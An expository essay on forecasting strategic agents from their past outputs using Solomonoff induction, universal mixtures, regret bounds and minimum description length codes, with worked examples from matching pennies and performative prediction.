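# Predicting a Strategic Agent from Its Past Outputs by Simplicity

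## The prediction problem and the terms it needs

Predicting a strategic agent by simplicity involves induction, statistics and game theory. An observer sees only the sequence of symbols that an agent outputs, not the agent's goal, its reasoning or the information it acts on. The observer forecasts the next symbol by trusting short descriptions of the sequence more than long ones, much as somebody who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10. An agent with a goal is harder to predict than a number series because it may behave differently once somebody tries to forecast it.

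*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) reduces the task to binary sequences. At time $t$ the observer has seen $x_1 \dots x_t$, each a 0 or a 1, and must state a probability for each possible value of $x_{t+1}$. A predictor is any exact rule that takes a finite string of 0s and 1s and returns a probability for each possible next symbol, with the two probabilities adding up to 1. Two symbols are enough because binary can encode any larger alphabet.

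A source is whatever produces the sequence, such as a coin, a market or a person. A strategic agent is a source that chooses its outputs to serve a goal, and its policy is the rule it uses to choose them based on what it has seen. The observer sees only the outputs, not the policy.

### Passive sources, adaptive sources and evaders

A source is passive if its outputs do not depend on the forecasts or on anything else the predictor does. A coin that lands on 1 a fifth of the time is passive. Strategic agents can be passive too, so having a goal does not by itself make an agent hard for the method to predict. For example, a shopkeeper who opens at nine on weekdays because customers come then, and who never hears of the forecast, is as easy to predict as a clock.

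The outputs of an adaptive source depend on the forecasts or on the predictor's moves. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a traffic service. If the service predicts that a route will be quiet, drivers switch to that route and fill it. A forecast can also make itself more likely to come true. If a platform predicts that a visitor will like a video and therefore displays it prominently, the visitor is more likely to click on it.

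*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) models such reactions with simple formulas. In one of them, an extreme forecast pulls the true probability back towards one half, as when voters stay at home because their candidate seems certain to win. If a candidate would have a 0.9 chance of winning with no published forecast, a forecast of 1 lowers that chance to 0.5, while a forecast of about 0.78 is correct because it lowers the chance to the same value. A forecast is self-consistent if it is still correct after the source has reacted to it.

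Some adaptive sources allow no such forecast. In an example from *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), officials order social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many Covid cases exceeds one half. Cases are low with distancing and high without it, so any forecast above one half leads to few cases and any other forecast leads to many. Every probability the forecaster could publish is therefore wrong, even though the officials are only trying to reduce infections.

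An evader wants the forecast to fail. The simplest one outputs 0 whenever the forecast makes 1 more likely, and 1 otherwise. To do this it must know the current forecast, but hiding the forecasts may not be enough to stop it. *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (2024) distinguishes an oblivious adversary, which can use only past outcomes, from an adaptive one, which can also use past forecasts. Neither sees the forecast for the current round. The oblivious adversary in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) still does considerable damage without seeing any forecasts. It uses the description of the forecaster's rule to simulate the whole exchange in advance, then releases the simulated outcomes one per round. If the rule has no randomness, the simulation reproduces the real forecasts exactly. If the rule includes random draws, the adversary can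 imitate its general behaviour but cannot know the draws.

### Matching pennies

The standard example of an evader is the agent in the game of matching pennies. The predictor and the agent each choose 0 or 1 at the same time. The predictor wins a penny from the agent if the choices match and loses one to the agent if they differ.

| | Agent plays 0 | Agent plays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor plays 0 | predictor +1, agent −1 | predictor −1, agent +1 |
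| Predictor plays 1 | predictor −1, agent +1 | predictor +1, agent −1 |

Suppose the agent plays 1 with probability $q$. A predictor that always plays 1 then wins an average of $q - (1-q) = 2q - 1$ pennies a round, and one that always plays 0 wins $1 - 2q$. One of these averages is positive unless $q = 1/2$, when both are zero. At $q = 0.7$, for example, always playing 1 wins 0.4 of a penny a round. The same argument applies with the roles exchanged, so at equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own policy, each plays 0 and 1 half the time. A policy like this, which chooses at random with set probabilities, is called a mixed strategy.

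Brand and Dowe (2016), in *The IMP game*, study the repeated version as a contest between a pursuer, who tries to copy, and an evader, who tries not to be copied. They trace the idea to Michael Scriven, who used it informally to argue that humans are innately unpredictable, and to Lewis and Richardson, who used the same set-up to argue against him. In repeated play, an even split between 0 and 1 is no longer enough to protect the evader. Each choice must also be independent of the earlier ones, since a player who strictly alternates splits the choices evenly but loses every round to an opponent who notices the pattern.

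The hard part is noticing a pattern in the opponent's play. Pavlovic, Seidel and Yahia (2015), in *Testing Randomness by Matching Pennies*, point out that twenty repetitions of 01 have probability $2^{-40}$ under fair coin tosses, the same as any other string of forty symbols, however irregular it looks. Counting frequencies helps a little. A check on pairs of symbols exposes a player who alternates 0 and 1, but the string formed by writing 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on in binary, one after another, passes every such check in the long run and is still easy to predict. Its pattern can be detected because a very short program prints it. Pavlovic and colleagues therefore have the matcher search for a description of the opponent's play that is shorter than the play itself, and extend that description to guess the next move.

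### Code length, log loss and regret

The usual unit of simplicity is the bit. An object's code length is the number of bits needed to write it in a fixed code. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* uses prefix codes, in which no code word is the beginning of another, so a reader can tell where each word ends without separators. One such code writes a as 0, b as 10 and c as 11.

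Short code words are a scarce resource. By Kraft's inequality, a prefix code with word lengths $L_1, L_2, \dots$ exists if and only if

$$2^{-L_1} + 2^{-L_2} + \dots \le 1.$$

The three-word code above uses the whole allowance, since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1, so no fourth word can be added. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) represents each word of length $L$ as an interval of length $2^{-L}$ on the line from 0 to 1. In a prefix code, these intervals never overlap.

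Positive numbers that add up to at most 1 can serve as probabilities, which links simplicity to forecasting. A codeword of length $L$ bits corresponds to a probability of $2^{-L}$, and an outcome of probability $p$ corresponds to a code length of $-\log_2 p$ bits, so an outcome with probability 1/8 takes three bits. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) states that the two scales are interchangeable up to rounding to whole bits. Grünwald notes that for a code over whole sequences, the rounding adds at most one bit in total.

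The same formula gives the log loss of a forecast, which is the penalty $-\log_2 p$ for having given probability $p$ to the symbol that occurred. A forecast of one half loses 1 bit whatever happens. A forecast of 0.9 loses 0.15 bits if the favoured symbol appears and 3.3 bits if it does not, and the loss is infinite if something given probability zero happens. Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the losses along a sequence add up to $-\log_2$ of the probability that the predictor gave to the whole sequence. Total log loss is therefore a code length, so anyone who can predict a record well can also compress it.

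Regret is a predictor's total loss minus that of a chosen comparison predictor. Over sixteen symbols, a predictor that always assigns probability 0.5 to the right symbol loses 16 bits, and one that always assigns it 0.9 loses about 2.4 bits. The first predictor's regret relative to the second is therefore about 13.6 bits.

Regret is a fair comparison for a passive source, because both predictors would have faced the same sequence. An adaptive source might have produced a different sequence if the observer had used the other predictor. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a forecasting rule can have lower loss than all its rivals on the data it brought about, yet higher loss than each rival would have had on the data that rival would have brought about. Low regret against an adaptive source therefore doesn't show that the observer would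 have done no better with another predictor.

### Sixteen symbols and two short rules

The most general choice of code is a programming language. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints the string and then halts. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Vitányi and Li, 2008) calls this program the string's shortest effective description. By the invariance theorem, switching from one general-purpose language to another changes the length by at most a constant that depends on the two languages and not on the string. No program can find the shortest description of every string, so in practice Kolmogorov complexity must be approximated.

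Most strings have no short description because there are far fewer short programs than strings. Grünwald calculates that with any code fixed in advance, the chance of saving more than 20 bits on a series of fair coin tosses is below one in a million. A large saving on a long record is therefore strong evidence that something other than chance produced it, though how the record will continue is a separate question.

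The string 0001000100010001 has an obvious short description, "repeat 0001", which makes the next symbol a 0. The rule "write 0001 four times, then 1110 four times, and keep alternating" fits all sixteen symbols just as well, but it makes the next symbol a 1.

The swapping rule is longer because it must specify the number 4 and the swap. In a simple code for whole numbers that Grünwald describes, the number 4 takes 5 bits. If the swap takes another 3 bits, the rule is 8 bits longer than plain repetition, so it gets $2^{-8}$, or 1/256, of plain repetition's weight. An observer who considers only these two rules forecasts 0 with a probability of about 0.996. If the agent is following the swapping rule, the observer loses about 8 bits on the seventeenth symbol and none afterwards, because that symbol rules out plain repetition.

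Weighing the rules in this way can give a different forecast from using only the most probable one. Vitányi and Li give the example of a coin whose chance of heads is 1/3 with probability 2/3, and 2/3 with probability 1/3. The most probable hypothesis puts the chance of heads at 1/3, but the best forecast is the weighted average of both, 4/9.

The figure of 0.996 may not be reliable, because it is based on only sixteen symbols. In an ordinary programming language, the loop that prints them takes more space than the symbols themselves, and in a language with a single command for "four times, then swap", the order of the two rules could reverse. Grünwald warns that on small samples the choice of hypothesis may depend on arbitrary details of syntax. Sterkenburg adds that the complexities of a given sequence under two different languages can differ by an arbitrarily large amount.

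The agent's motives are also a concern. In matching pennies, the swapping rule is a sensible plan for a player who expects the stakes to rise after round sixteen. The player loses while the stakes are low and the opponent is learning the pattern, then wins at higher stakes while the opponent still relies on it. The rule's 8 extra bits of length don't reflect this incentive.

### The question that divides the views

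A short description may not capture an agent that can react to forecasts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace this doubt to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasts differ from forecasts of natural events because a published forecast sets off activity that changes the outcome. The evader's policy fits in one line (output whichever symbol the forecast makes less likely), but the sequence it produces depends on who is forecasting.

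One answer is that an agent is just another computable source, and that a universal mixture will learn to predict it. A universal mixture is a weighted average of all the predictors in a very wide class, with more weight on those that have short descriptions. A more practical approach is the minimum description length principle (MDL), which chooses the model that gives the shortest total description of model and data. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) presents MDL as a theory of inductive inference. Others think the shortest way to describe an agent is to state its goal and derive its outputs from that goal.

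One sceptical argument is the diagonal argument, which Sterkenburg takes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Given any computable predictor, one can construct a computable sequence on which it fails. Some game theorists are sceptical because rational players may assign zero probability to what their opponents actually do, and so never learn to predict them. Perdomo, by contrast, argues that a forecaster can always make valid forecasts, however strongly they influence events, if the forecaster treats that influence as part of what there is to learn. Some forecasters would instead randomise their forecasts without modelling the agent, to get guarantees that hold whatever the agent does.

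## The case for treating an agent as one more computable source

An agent with a goal chooses its outputs by some procedure. If a computer could carry out that procedure, the agent is a computable source. A predictor that covers every computable source will then learn to predict the agent without working out what it wants. Ray Solomonoff proposed such a predictor in 1964, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter has since argued that it gives a single theory of prediction for all problems.

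*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes an agent as a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory. In each round, the agent reads the history so far and writes an output. Its environment is another Turing machine, which reads that output and writes a reply. The two have the same form until Hutter adds a reward to the replies and looks for the policy that collects the most reward. The reward explains why the agent has its policy, but an observer who knows the policy can predict the outputs without knowing the reward. Pursuing a goal well doesn't make a policy uncomputable. If the agent knows its environment and there are finitely many moves and rounds, a program can find the best policy by checking every possible course of play.

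### Building the universal mixture

Each hypothesis in a universal mixture is itself a predictor. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) gives the examples of a fair coin, for which heads always has probability 1/2, and a deck of cards in a fixed order, for which the next card has probability 1.

The observer gives each hypothesis a starting weight and predicts each symbol using the weighted average of the hypotheses' forecasts. After seeing the symbol, the observer multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave that symbol, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Here is an example with three hypotheses and an agent that outputs 1 twice.

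| | At the start | After 1 | After 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of "always 1" | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Weight of "alternate, starting with 1" | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Weight of "fair coin" | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Forecast probability of 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 5/6 |

The second 1 eliminates the alternating rule, which gave it a probability of zero. The fair coin remains possible but loses weight to the rule that predicted both symbols with certainty.

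The whole calculation fits in one formula. Let $\mu_i(x)$ be the probability that hypothesis $i$ gives to an entire record $x$, and let $w(i)$ be its starting weight. The mixture gives the record the probability

$$\xi(x) = \sum_i w(i)\,\mu_i(x),$$

and its forecast probability for a next symbol $a$ is $\xi(xa)/\xi(x)$.

To make the mixture universal, the observer includes every computable predictor. There are infinitely many, but their programs can be put in a single list, so all the predictors can have positive weights that add up to at most 1. Solomonoff's approach gives predictor $i$ the weight $2^{-K(i)}$, where $K(i)$ is the length in bits of its shortest program, and Kraft's inequality keeps the total within this limit. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, traces this choice to two old principles. Epicurus advised keeping every explanation that fits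 the evidence, so every computable hypothesis gets some weight. Occam's razor favours simple explanations, so hypotheses with shorter programs get more weight.

Up to a constant factor, the same mixture $\xi(x)$ is also the probability that a universal machine, which can run any program, produces output beginning with $x$ when fair coin tosses determine its program. A particular 20-bit program comes up with probability $2^{-20}$, so the shortest programs that print the record contribute most.

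No program can list all the computable predictors and nothing else, because no program can check for every candidate whether it always returns proper probabilities. Leonid Levin avoided this problem by admitting a wider set of rules, including some whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below. The bounds in this section hold with or without Levin's extension, but no program can compute the mixture's forecasts exactly in either case.

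### The cost of a 100-bit policy

The main guarantee takes two lines to prove. Every term in the sum for $\xi(x)$ is zero or positive, so the sum is at least as large as any one of its terms:

$$\xi(x) \ge w(i)\,\mu_i(x).$$

Sterkenburg and Hutter call this property dominance. Taking $-\log_2$ of both sides turns the probabilities into total log losses, and gives

$$\text{loss of the mixture} - \text{loss of predictor } i \;\le\; -\log_2 w(i).$$

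The left-hand side is the mixture's regret relative to predictor $i$. The proof assumes nothing about where the record came from, so the bound holds on every sequence. In the example with three hypotheses, "always 1" has weight 1/4, so the mixture loses at most 2 bits more than that rule. If the agent keeps playing 1, the mixture's total loss is 1.4 bits after two rounds and rises gradually towards 2.

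Suppose the shortest program for an agent's policy is 100 bits long. The policy's weight is only $2^{-100}$, but the total regret is about 100 bits however long the sequence lasts. That averages 0.1 bits a round over a thousand rounds and 0.0001 bits over a million.

If the policy is deterministic, a predictor that knew it would have zero loss, so the mixture's total loss is at most 100 bits. An observer who always guesses the symbol with the higher probability under the mixture will then be wrong at most 100 times, because each wrong guess means the actual symbol had a probability of at most one half, which adds at least 1 bit to the loss. In general, this limit can't be made much lower. *General Loss Bounds for Universal Sequence Prediction* (Hutter, 2001) shows that for some sets of $N$ equally weighted hypotheses, the mixture makes at least $\log_2 N$ errors on one of them. With $2^{100}$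 hypotheses, that is at least 100 errors.

Many agents are partly random. Suppose one departs from its rule in a tenth of rounds. Even a predictor that knew the policy would then guess wrong 1,000 times in 10,000 rounds. Hutter's bound for this case limits the mixture to about 600 more errors on average. Over a million rounds, the limit is about 5,300 errors beyond the unavoidable 100,000, so the maximum excess falls from 6% of rounds to about 0.5%.

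One hundred bits is only about a dozen characters of ordinary text, and a person's habits may take far more to describe. For such agents the total bound can be too pessimistic, because the early outputs may reveal most of those habits. Hutter gives the example of a source that repeats one picture, which takes a million bits to describe. The total bound allows about a million errors. A different bound, on future errors, depends on how many more bits are needed to describe the source given its past outputs, and this number is very small once the observer has seen one copy of the picture.

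These bounds do not determine when the errors will occur, which matters if the agent saves a change of pattern for the rounds with the highest stakes. Hutter calculates that after $n$ identical symbols, the mixture gives a different next symbol a probability of roughly $2^{-K(n)}$, where $K(n)$ is the length of the shortest program for the number $n$. A change is therefore given a higher probability at a simple number such as $2^{20}$ than at a typical number of similar size, but that probability may still be far too small to change the observer's guess. Hutter's error bounds also cover stakes that vary from round to round, but the permitted excess loss grows in proportion to the largest stake, so the bounds do not rule out the agent winning the one round that matters to it.

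### Convergence to the true probabilities

The regret bound compares predictors with each other. If the agent's policy is one of the hypotheses, the difference between the mixture's forecasts and the true probabilities also shrinks to zero with probability 1. This result, known as Bayesian consistency, follows from a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. The theorem requires every event with positive probability under the true source to have positive probability under the mixture, which dominance guarantees.

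If an agent is deterministic, the mixture's total loss over an endless sequence is finite. The mixture's loss in each round must therefore shrink towards zero, so the probability it assigns to the correct symbol must approach 1.

The observer has to give the true hypothesis positive weight, and some standard methods don't. Laplace's rule spreads the starting weight evenly over every possible frequency of 1s, so the single hypothesis that the agent always plays 1 gets zero weight. After a hundred 1s in a row, the chance of another hundred under this rule is only about 0.5. If the observer instead gives half of the starting weight to "always 1" and spreads the rest evenly, Hutter calculates that the chance is 0.995.

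Solomonoff also bounded the total error over all rounds. Let $p_t$ be the true probability of a 1 in round $t$, given the record so far, and let $q_t$ be the mixture's forecast. If the true source has weight $w$, then

$$\sum_t \mathbf{E}\big[(p_t - q_t)^2\big] \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1}{w},$$

where $\mathbf{E}$ is the average over the records that the source could produce. The proof starts from the regret bound. Measured with natural logarithms, the mixture's average surplus loss over all rounds is at most $\ln(1/w)$. In any single round the average surplus is at least $2(p_t-q_t)^2$, a fact known as Pinsker's inequality, and dividing by 2 gives the result.

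Hutter's 2001 version has $\ln(1/w)$ on the right without the factor of one half, but only because he adds the squared error for 0 to the squared error for 1, which are equal in a binary forecast.

For the 100-bit policy, $\ln(1/w)$ is 69.3, so the squared errors add up to at most 34.7. On average, the forecast is therefore off by more than 0.1 in fewer than 3,500 rounds, even if play never ends. But a forecast with the correct probability may not be useful. If an agent plays matching pennies by tossing a fair coin, the mixture's forecasts settle at one half, which gives the observer no advantage.

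### Agents that respond to past moves

Many statistical methods assume that observations are independent, or that the source is stationary, meaning that its statistical pattern stays the same over time. Strategic agents often violate both assumptions. For example, an agent in matching pennies might count the predictor's past choices and play the opposite of the more common one. The frequencies of its outputs then change whenever the predictor's habits do. But the agent's policy takes one line to write down, and Hutter's results require neither independence nor stationarity, so the mixture covers this agent.

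The predictor's own moves can enter the mixture in two ways. If the hypotheses describe only the sequence of the agent's outputs, each must also include a program for the predictor's moves. An agent with a 100-bit policy, facing a predictor with a 50-bit rule, may then take about 150 bits to describe. Alternatively, each hypothesis can be a policy that reads the predictor's past moves from the record. The hypothesis then doesn't have to describe those moves, and the regret bound is about 100 bits. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses this kind of mixture for an agent that predicts its environment. Because agent and environment have the same form, the mixture works just as well for predicting an agent.

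With this arrangement, the agent may react to anything earlier in the game, including moves the predictor chose using the uncomputable mixture. The agent's policy only has to be computable given the moves as input. The mixture still learns such an adaptive source.

The mixture learns only how the agent responds to the moves that the predictor actually makes. Leike and Hutter note that such a predictor need not be right about actions it never takes. If the observer in matching pennies always plays 0, its forecasts may become excellent while it has no idea what the agent would do against a run of 1s. Trying other moves would show this, but the observer might lose money in the meantime.

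### An agent that sees the current forecast

These results require that everything the agent reacts to is already in the record when the observer makes the forecast. Hutter's 2001 paper makes the stricter assumption that decisions don't affect what happens next, just as deciding whether to carry an umbrella doesn't change the weather.

An evader that sees the current forecast violates the computability requirement. Suppose it receives the mixture's forecast in every round and always outputs the less likely symbol. It must be given the forecasts because no program can compute them. The resulting sequence cannot be computable either. If it were, some computable predictor would forecast it perfectly, and by the regret bound the mixture's total loss would be finite. But the mixture gives each actual symbol a probability of at most one half, so it loses at least 1 bit in every round.

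The regret bound still holds, because it holds on every sequence, and it now implies that the other predictors do badly too. No computable predictor beats a constant forecast of one half by more than the length of its own program. After 1,000 rounds, for example, the constant forecast has lost exactly 1,000 bits and the mixture has lost at least 1,000. A predictor with a 100-bit program can do at most 100 bits better than the mixture, so it has lost at least 900.

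Low regret is of little use to the observer here. An observer who always plays the symbol with the higher probability under the mixture loses a penny in every round of matching pennies, whereas one who tosses a coin breaks even on average. The mixture's log loss is still close to that of a fair-coin forecast, because the fair coin is one of its hypotheses and has a short program. Forecasts of 0.49 and 0.51 for a symbol have almost the same log loss, but they lead the observer to play different symbols.

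Agents that react less aggressively may remain predictable. A voter who is only slightly influenced by the polls could produce a sequence that some computable predictor forecasts well, in which case the mixture will do nearly as well. The same holds when the agent draws on a process that no program can reproduce, such as a coin whose exact bias is an uncomputable number. A simple predictor that estimates the frequency of heads has a regret of about $\tfrac12\log_2 n$ bits plus a constant after $n$ tosses, and the logarithmic term is only about 10 bits after a million tosses. Hutter shows that the mixture adds only another constant. How well the mixture predicts an agent outside the class therefore depends on whether some computable predictor does well against it. An agent that itself uses a universal mixture to choose its moves is also outside the class, so when two such agents play each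 other, neither is in the other's class.

### The choice of universal machine

A common objection is that the theory doesn't specify which programming language, or equivalently which universal machine, determines the length of each program. Leike and Hutter show that this leaves a lot of freedom. If any universal mixture is given a total weight of 0.001 and any single computable predictor is given the remaining 0.999, the result is another universal mixture, with its own universal machine.

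For example, after the string 0001000100010001, the observer who favoured plain repetition over the longer swapping rule forecast a 0 with probability 0.996. Another observer who put a weight of 0.999 on the swapping rule would forecast a 1 with probability of at least 0.999. Both observers have seen the same sixteen symbols and follow the theory correctly.

Solomonoff's defenders can reply that the mistake does limited harm. The altered mixture gives every sequence at least a thousandth of the probability that the original gave it, so its total loss is at most 10 bits greater, which will hardly matter if the agent plays for long enough. More generally, changing the machine changes the number of errors on a computable sequence by at most a constant.

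But the constant can be arbitrarily large. Leike and Hutter point out that if a machine's shortest program has more than $m$ bits, the theory doesn't guarantee fewer than $m$ errors in the first $m$ rounds. Many strategic encounters are short, and an agent that plays fifty rounds may leave before the guarantee applies.

The search for a natural universal machine has not settled which one to use. Markus Müller tried to derive one by having universal machines simulate each other at random, with easier simulations more likely. He looked for a stable long-run distribution over the machines, but none exists. One could instead require a machine that a standard machine can simulate with a short program, but then someone has to choose the standard machine.

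Hutter accepts that forecasts from very short sequences can be arbitrary. He proposes putting everything the observer already knows, ideally all of science, before the agent's record. The combined sequence is long, so the choice among reasonable machines should matter less. This is a good answer when the background knowledge covers many similar agents, such as earlier opponents in the same game. It is weaker for an agent unlike any the observer has seen, because the background then provides little evidence about which policy the agent is likely to follow.

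A bad choice of machine is most harmful when the predictor plans ahead. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter, chooses actions by their expected future reward under a universal mixture. Leike and Hutter construct a mixture that gives a large weight to the hypothesis that any departure from a certain policy leads to zero reward forever. As long as AIXI follows the policy, its observations never count against the hypothesis, so it never learns that the hypothesis is false. In a prediction task, AIXI can get stuck with a policy that predicts only a third of the symbols correctly, which is worse than random guessing. A predictor that cares only about the current round is unaffected, because the hypothesis threatens only a loss of future reward. An observer who plays a long game against a responsive agent has to plan ahead, and so is exposed to the same problem.

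Sterkenburg adds that for any two universal mixtures, there are sequences on which their forecasts never converge to each other. Bayesian consistency implies that such disagreement has probability zero when the source is computable, so the risk is mainly from sources outside the class, including an evader that sees the forecasts.

### Whether simplicity does the work

Sterkenburg also doubts that the theory supports Occam's razor. The mixture is reliable because of dominance, which requires only that every hypothesis have some positive weight. The proof of the regret bound does not use program length. An observer who gave complicated hypotheses more weight than simple ones would still eventually learn to predict every computable source.

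He supports this with a theorem about a machine running random programs. When fair coin tosses generate the programs, short programs are more likely than long ones. But any other computable random process that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability can replace the coin tosses, and the set of universal mixtures stays exactly the same. The link between high probability and short description therefore comes from one way of representing the mixtures, and their reliability doesn't depend on it.

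Hutter's work suggests that the weights determine how long learning takes. The bound on the loss is $-\log_2 w(i)$, so a larger weight on the true policy means a smaller guaranteed loss. The weights cannot add up to more than 1, so an observer has to choose which policies to favour. Hutter proves that the weights $2^{-K(i)}$ are nearly the best choice, because their guaranteed loss exceeds that of any other computable set of weights by at most about the length of the program that computes the other set. If that program is short, switching to the other weights cannot lower the guaranteed loss much.

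This answer again depends on the universal machine, because "short" means short in the chosen language. Sterkenburg points out that every set of weights corresponds to some code, so anyone can claim to prefer simple hypotheses, and the advice to prefer them has no content until someone chooses the code.

Sterkenburg's argument is convincing for endless sequences, where any positive weight is enough, but the size of the weights matters a great deal on a finite record. Suppose an agent's policy takes 100 bits to describe in one language and 1,000 in another. Mixtures based on either language will eventually learn it, but over a match of 500 rounds the second language's regret bound is uninformative, since a fair-coin forecast would lose only 500 bits. A preference for short descriptions speeds up learning if real agents tend to have policies that are short in the observer's language. Whether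 they do depends on the agents and can't be inferred from the bounds, which hold either way.

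## Choosing the shortest model in practice

No program can compute the universal mixture, so an observer needs something simpler to make forecasts. Jorma Rissanen proposed MDL as a workable version in 1978, and according to Vitányi and Li, Solomonoff's work inspired him. The observer lists models and fixes a code for naming them. The search for the shortest description covers only this list, not every possible program, so a computer can often complete or approximate it.

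In Rissanen's original version, which *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) also uses, the observer minimises the sum of two lengths:

$$L(\text{model}) + L(\text{record given the model}).$$

A more detailed model usually makes the first part longer and the second part shorter.

### A rule that fits 34 moves out of 40

Suppose an agent playing matching pennies seems to repeat its choice after a win and switch after a loss. This rule fits 34 of the 40 moves after the first. The observer knows who won each round, so the rule and a list of the 6 exceptions are enough to reconstruct those moves from the first one.

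To list the exceptions, the observer first states how many there are. The number can be anything from 0 to 40, so this takes $\log_2 41$, or 5.4 bits. There are 3,838,380 ways to choose 6 moves out of 40, so stating which moves they are takes another 21.9 bits. The total is

$$\log_2 41 + \log_2 \binom{40}{6} \approx 27.2 \text{ bits}.$$

A fair-coin model needs 40 bits for the same record, so the rule is worth using if the observer can state it in under 12.8 bits. If stating it takes 5 bits, the full description is 32.2 bits long, 7.8 bits shorter than the fair-coin description. If the agent were tossing a fair coin, the probability of the rule saving this many bits would be below 1 in 200.

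An observer can give the rule a short code without believing it. Grünwald and Roos call such choices "luckiness functions", which determine the kinds of record the observer will predict well early on. An observer may favour a rule because it would be useful if it worked, while expecting a more complicated one to do better later. This makes the choice of language less of a philosophical problem than it is for Solomonoff's theory, though a poor choice still adds bits to the code.

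### Three ways to code the same record

We can also treat the rule as a probabilistic model in which the agent departs from it with probability $\theta$ on each move. The best-fitting value is 6/40, or 0.15. With that value the record takes only 24.4 bits, but nobody knew the value in advance. Rissanen and others developed several codes that deal with this problem.

A two-part code begins with the value of $\theta$. If the observer allows the ten values 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, encoding one takes 3.3 bits and the total is 27.7 bits.

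Normalised maximum likelihood (NML) avoids stating a value. It gives a record $x$ of length $n$ the probability

$$p_{\text{NML}}(x) = \frac{p_{\hat\theta(x)}(x)}{\sum_y p_{\hat\theta(y)}(y)},$$

where $\hat\theta(x)$ is the value that fits $x$ best and $y$ runs over all records of length $n$. The best-fit probabilities add up to more than 1, because each record uses its own favourite value, and the division corrects for this. The logarithm of the denominator measures the complexity of the model. For a single error rate and 40 moves it is 3.1 bits. Every record pays this same surcharge, and no other code has a smaller worst-case regret relative to the best-fitting value.

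Prequential coding, which Rissanen and the statistician Philip Dawid proposed in 1984, scores a model by its successive forecasts. The observer forecasts each move from the earlier ones and adds up the log losses:

$$L(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} -\log_2 p_{\hat\theta(x_1 \dots x_{t-1})}(x_t).$$

The estimated probability of an exception must not be 0 or 1, because a single surprise would then take infinitely many bits to encode. After $t$ moves with $e$ exceptions, one suitable estimate for the next move is $(e+\tfrac12)/(t+1)$.

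| Code, for 40 moves | 6 exceptions | No exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Listing the exceptions | 27.2 bits | 5.4 bits |
| Two-part, ten possible error rates | 27.7 bits | 6.3 bits |
| NML | 27.5 bits | 3.1 bits |
| Prequential | 27.4 bits | 3.5 bits |

Listing the exceptions is equivalent to a forecasting method. An observer who forecasts each exception with probability $(e+1)/(t+2)$ has a total log loss of exactly $\log_2 41 + \log_2\binom{40}{6}$ bits on this record. Choosing the shortest description therefore means choosing the model whose forecasts have done best so far. Grünwald and Roos compare this to cross-validation, in which a statistician tests a model on data withheld from it, except that here the tests only use earlier data to forecast later data.

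Prequential codes are usually more convenient than NML for predicting an agent, because NML's probabilities depend on the length of the whole record. Grünwald and Roos calculate that under NML the probability that the first two outputs are both 0 is 0.4 if the match lasts two rounds and about 0.397 if it lasts three. An observer who doesn't know when play will end can't tell which figure to use.

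For well-behaved models with $k$ adjustable parameters, all these codes have roughly the same cost:

$$L(x) \le -\log_2 p_{\hat\theta(x)}(x) + \frac{k}{2}\log_2 n + C,$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on $n$. For prequential codes this holds only on average, and only if the model is true. The middle term arises because $n$ observations determine a parameter to within about $1/\sqrt n$. Only about $\sqrt n$ values are worth distinguishing, and stating one of them takes $\tfrac12\log_2 n$ bits. Each parameter therefore costs about 2.7 bits at 40 moves and 5 bits at 1,000.

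Suppose the observer considers separate error rates for moves after a win and moves after a loss, with 20 moves of each kind. If all 6 exceptions came after losses, listing them by group takes 24.0 bits, compared with 27.2 for a single rate, so two rates are better. If 3 came after wins and 3 after losses, listing them by group takes 29.1 bits, so one rate is better. A model with a separate probability for each combination of the agent's last three moves has 8 parameters, which take about 21 bits to describe at 40 moves. That is more than half the bits the coin model needs, so only a very good fit would justify the larger model on a record this short.

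### When the agent changes its rule

After move 40, the agent starts doing the opposite of what the rule predicts. If the observer keeps the error rate at 0.15, each move takes 2.74 bits to encode, 1.74 more than under the coin model, so the rule loses its 7.8-bit lead within 5 moves.

An observer who updates the error rate by the formula $(e+1)/(t+2)$ loses the lead in 7 moves. But if that observer has no other model, the rule's prediction remains more probable for 28 moves, and the observer guesses wrong on every one. At a penny a move, these losses cancel the 28 pennies that an observer following the rule from the start would have won.

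Averaging over several models doesn't remove this inertia if each model describes a single unchanging rule. For example, van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008), in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*, forecast the text of *The Picture of Dorian Gray* character by character with two models, one using only the previous character and the other using the previous two. After 100,000 characters, the simpler model was about 40,000 bits ahead, but the more complex one began to predict better. The weighted average kept relying on the simpler model until about character 310,000, when the two models' total bit counts were equal.

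Their remedy, the switch distribution, treats the moment of change as one more unknown. In the simplest case the observer uses predictor $p_0$ at first and $p_1$ from round $i$ onwards, and averages over all possible values of $i$:

$$p_{\text{sw}}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi(i)\; p_0(x_1 \dots x_{i-1})\; p_1(x_i \dots x_n \mid x_1 \dots x_{i-1}).$$

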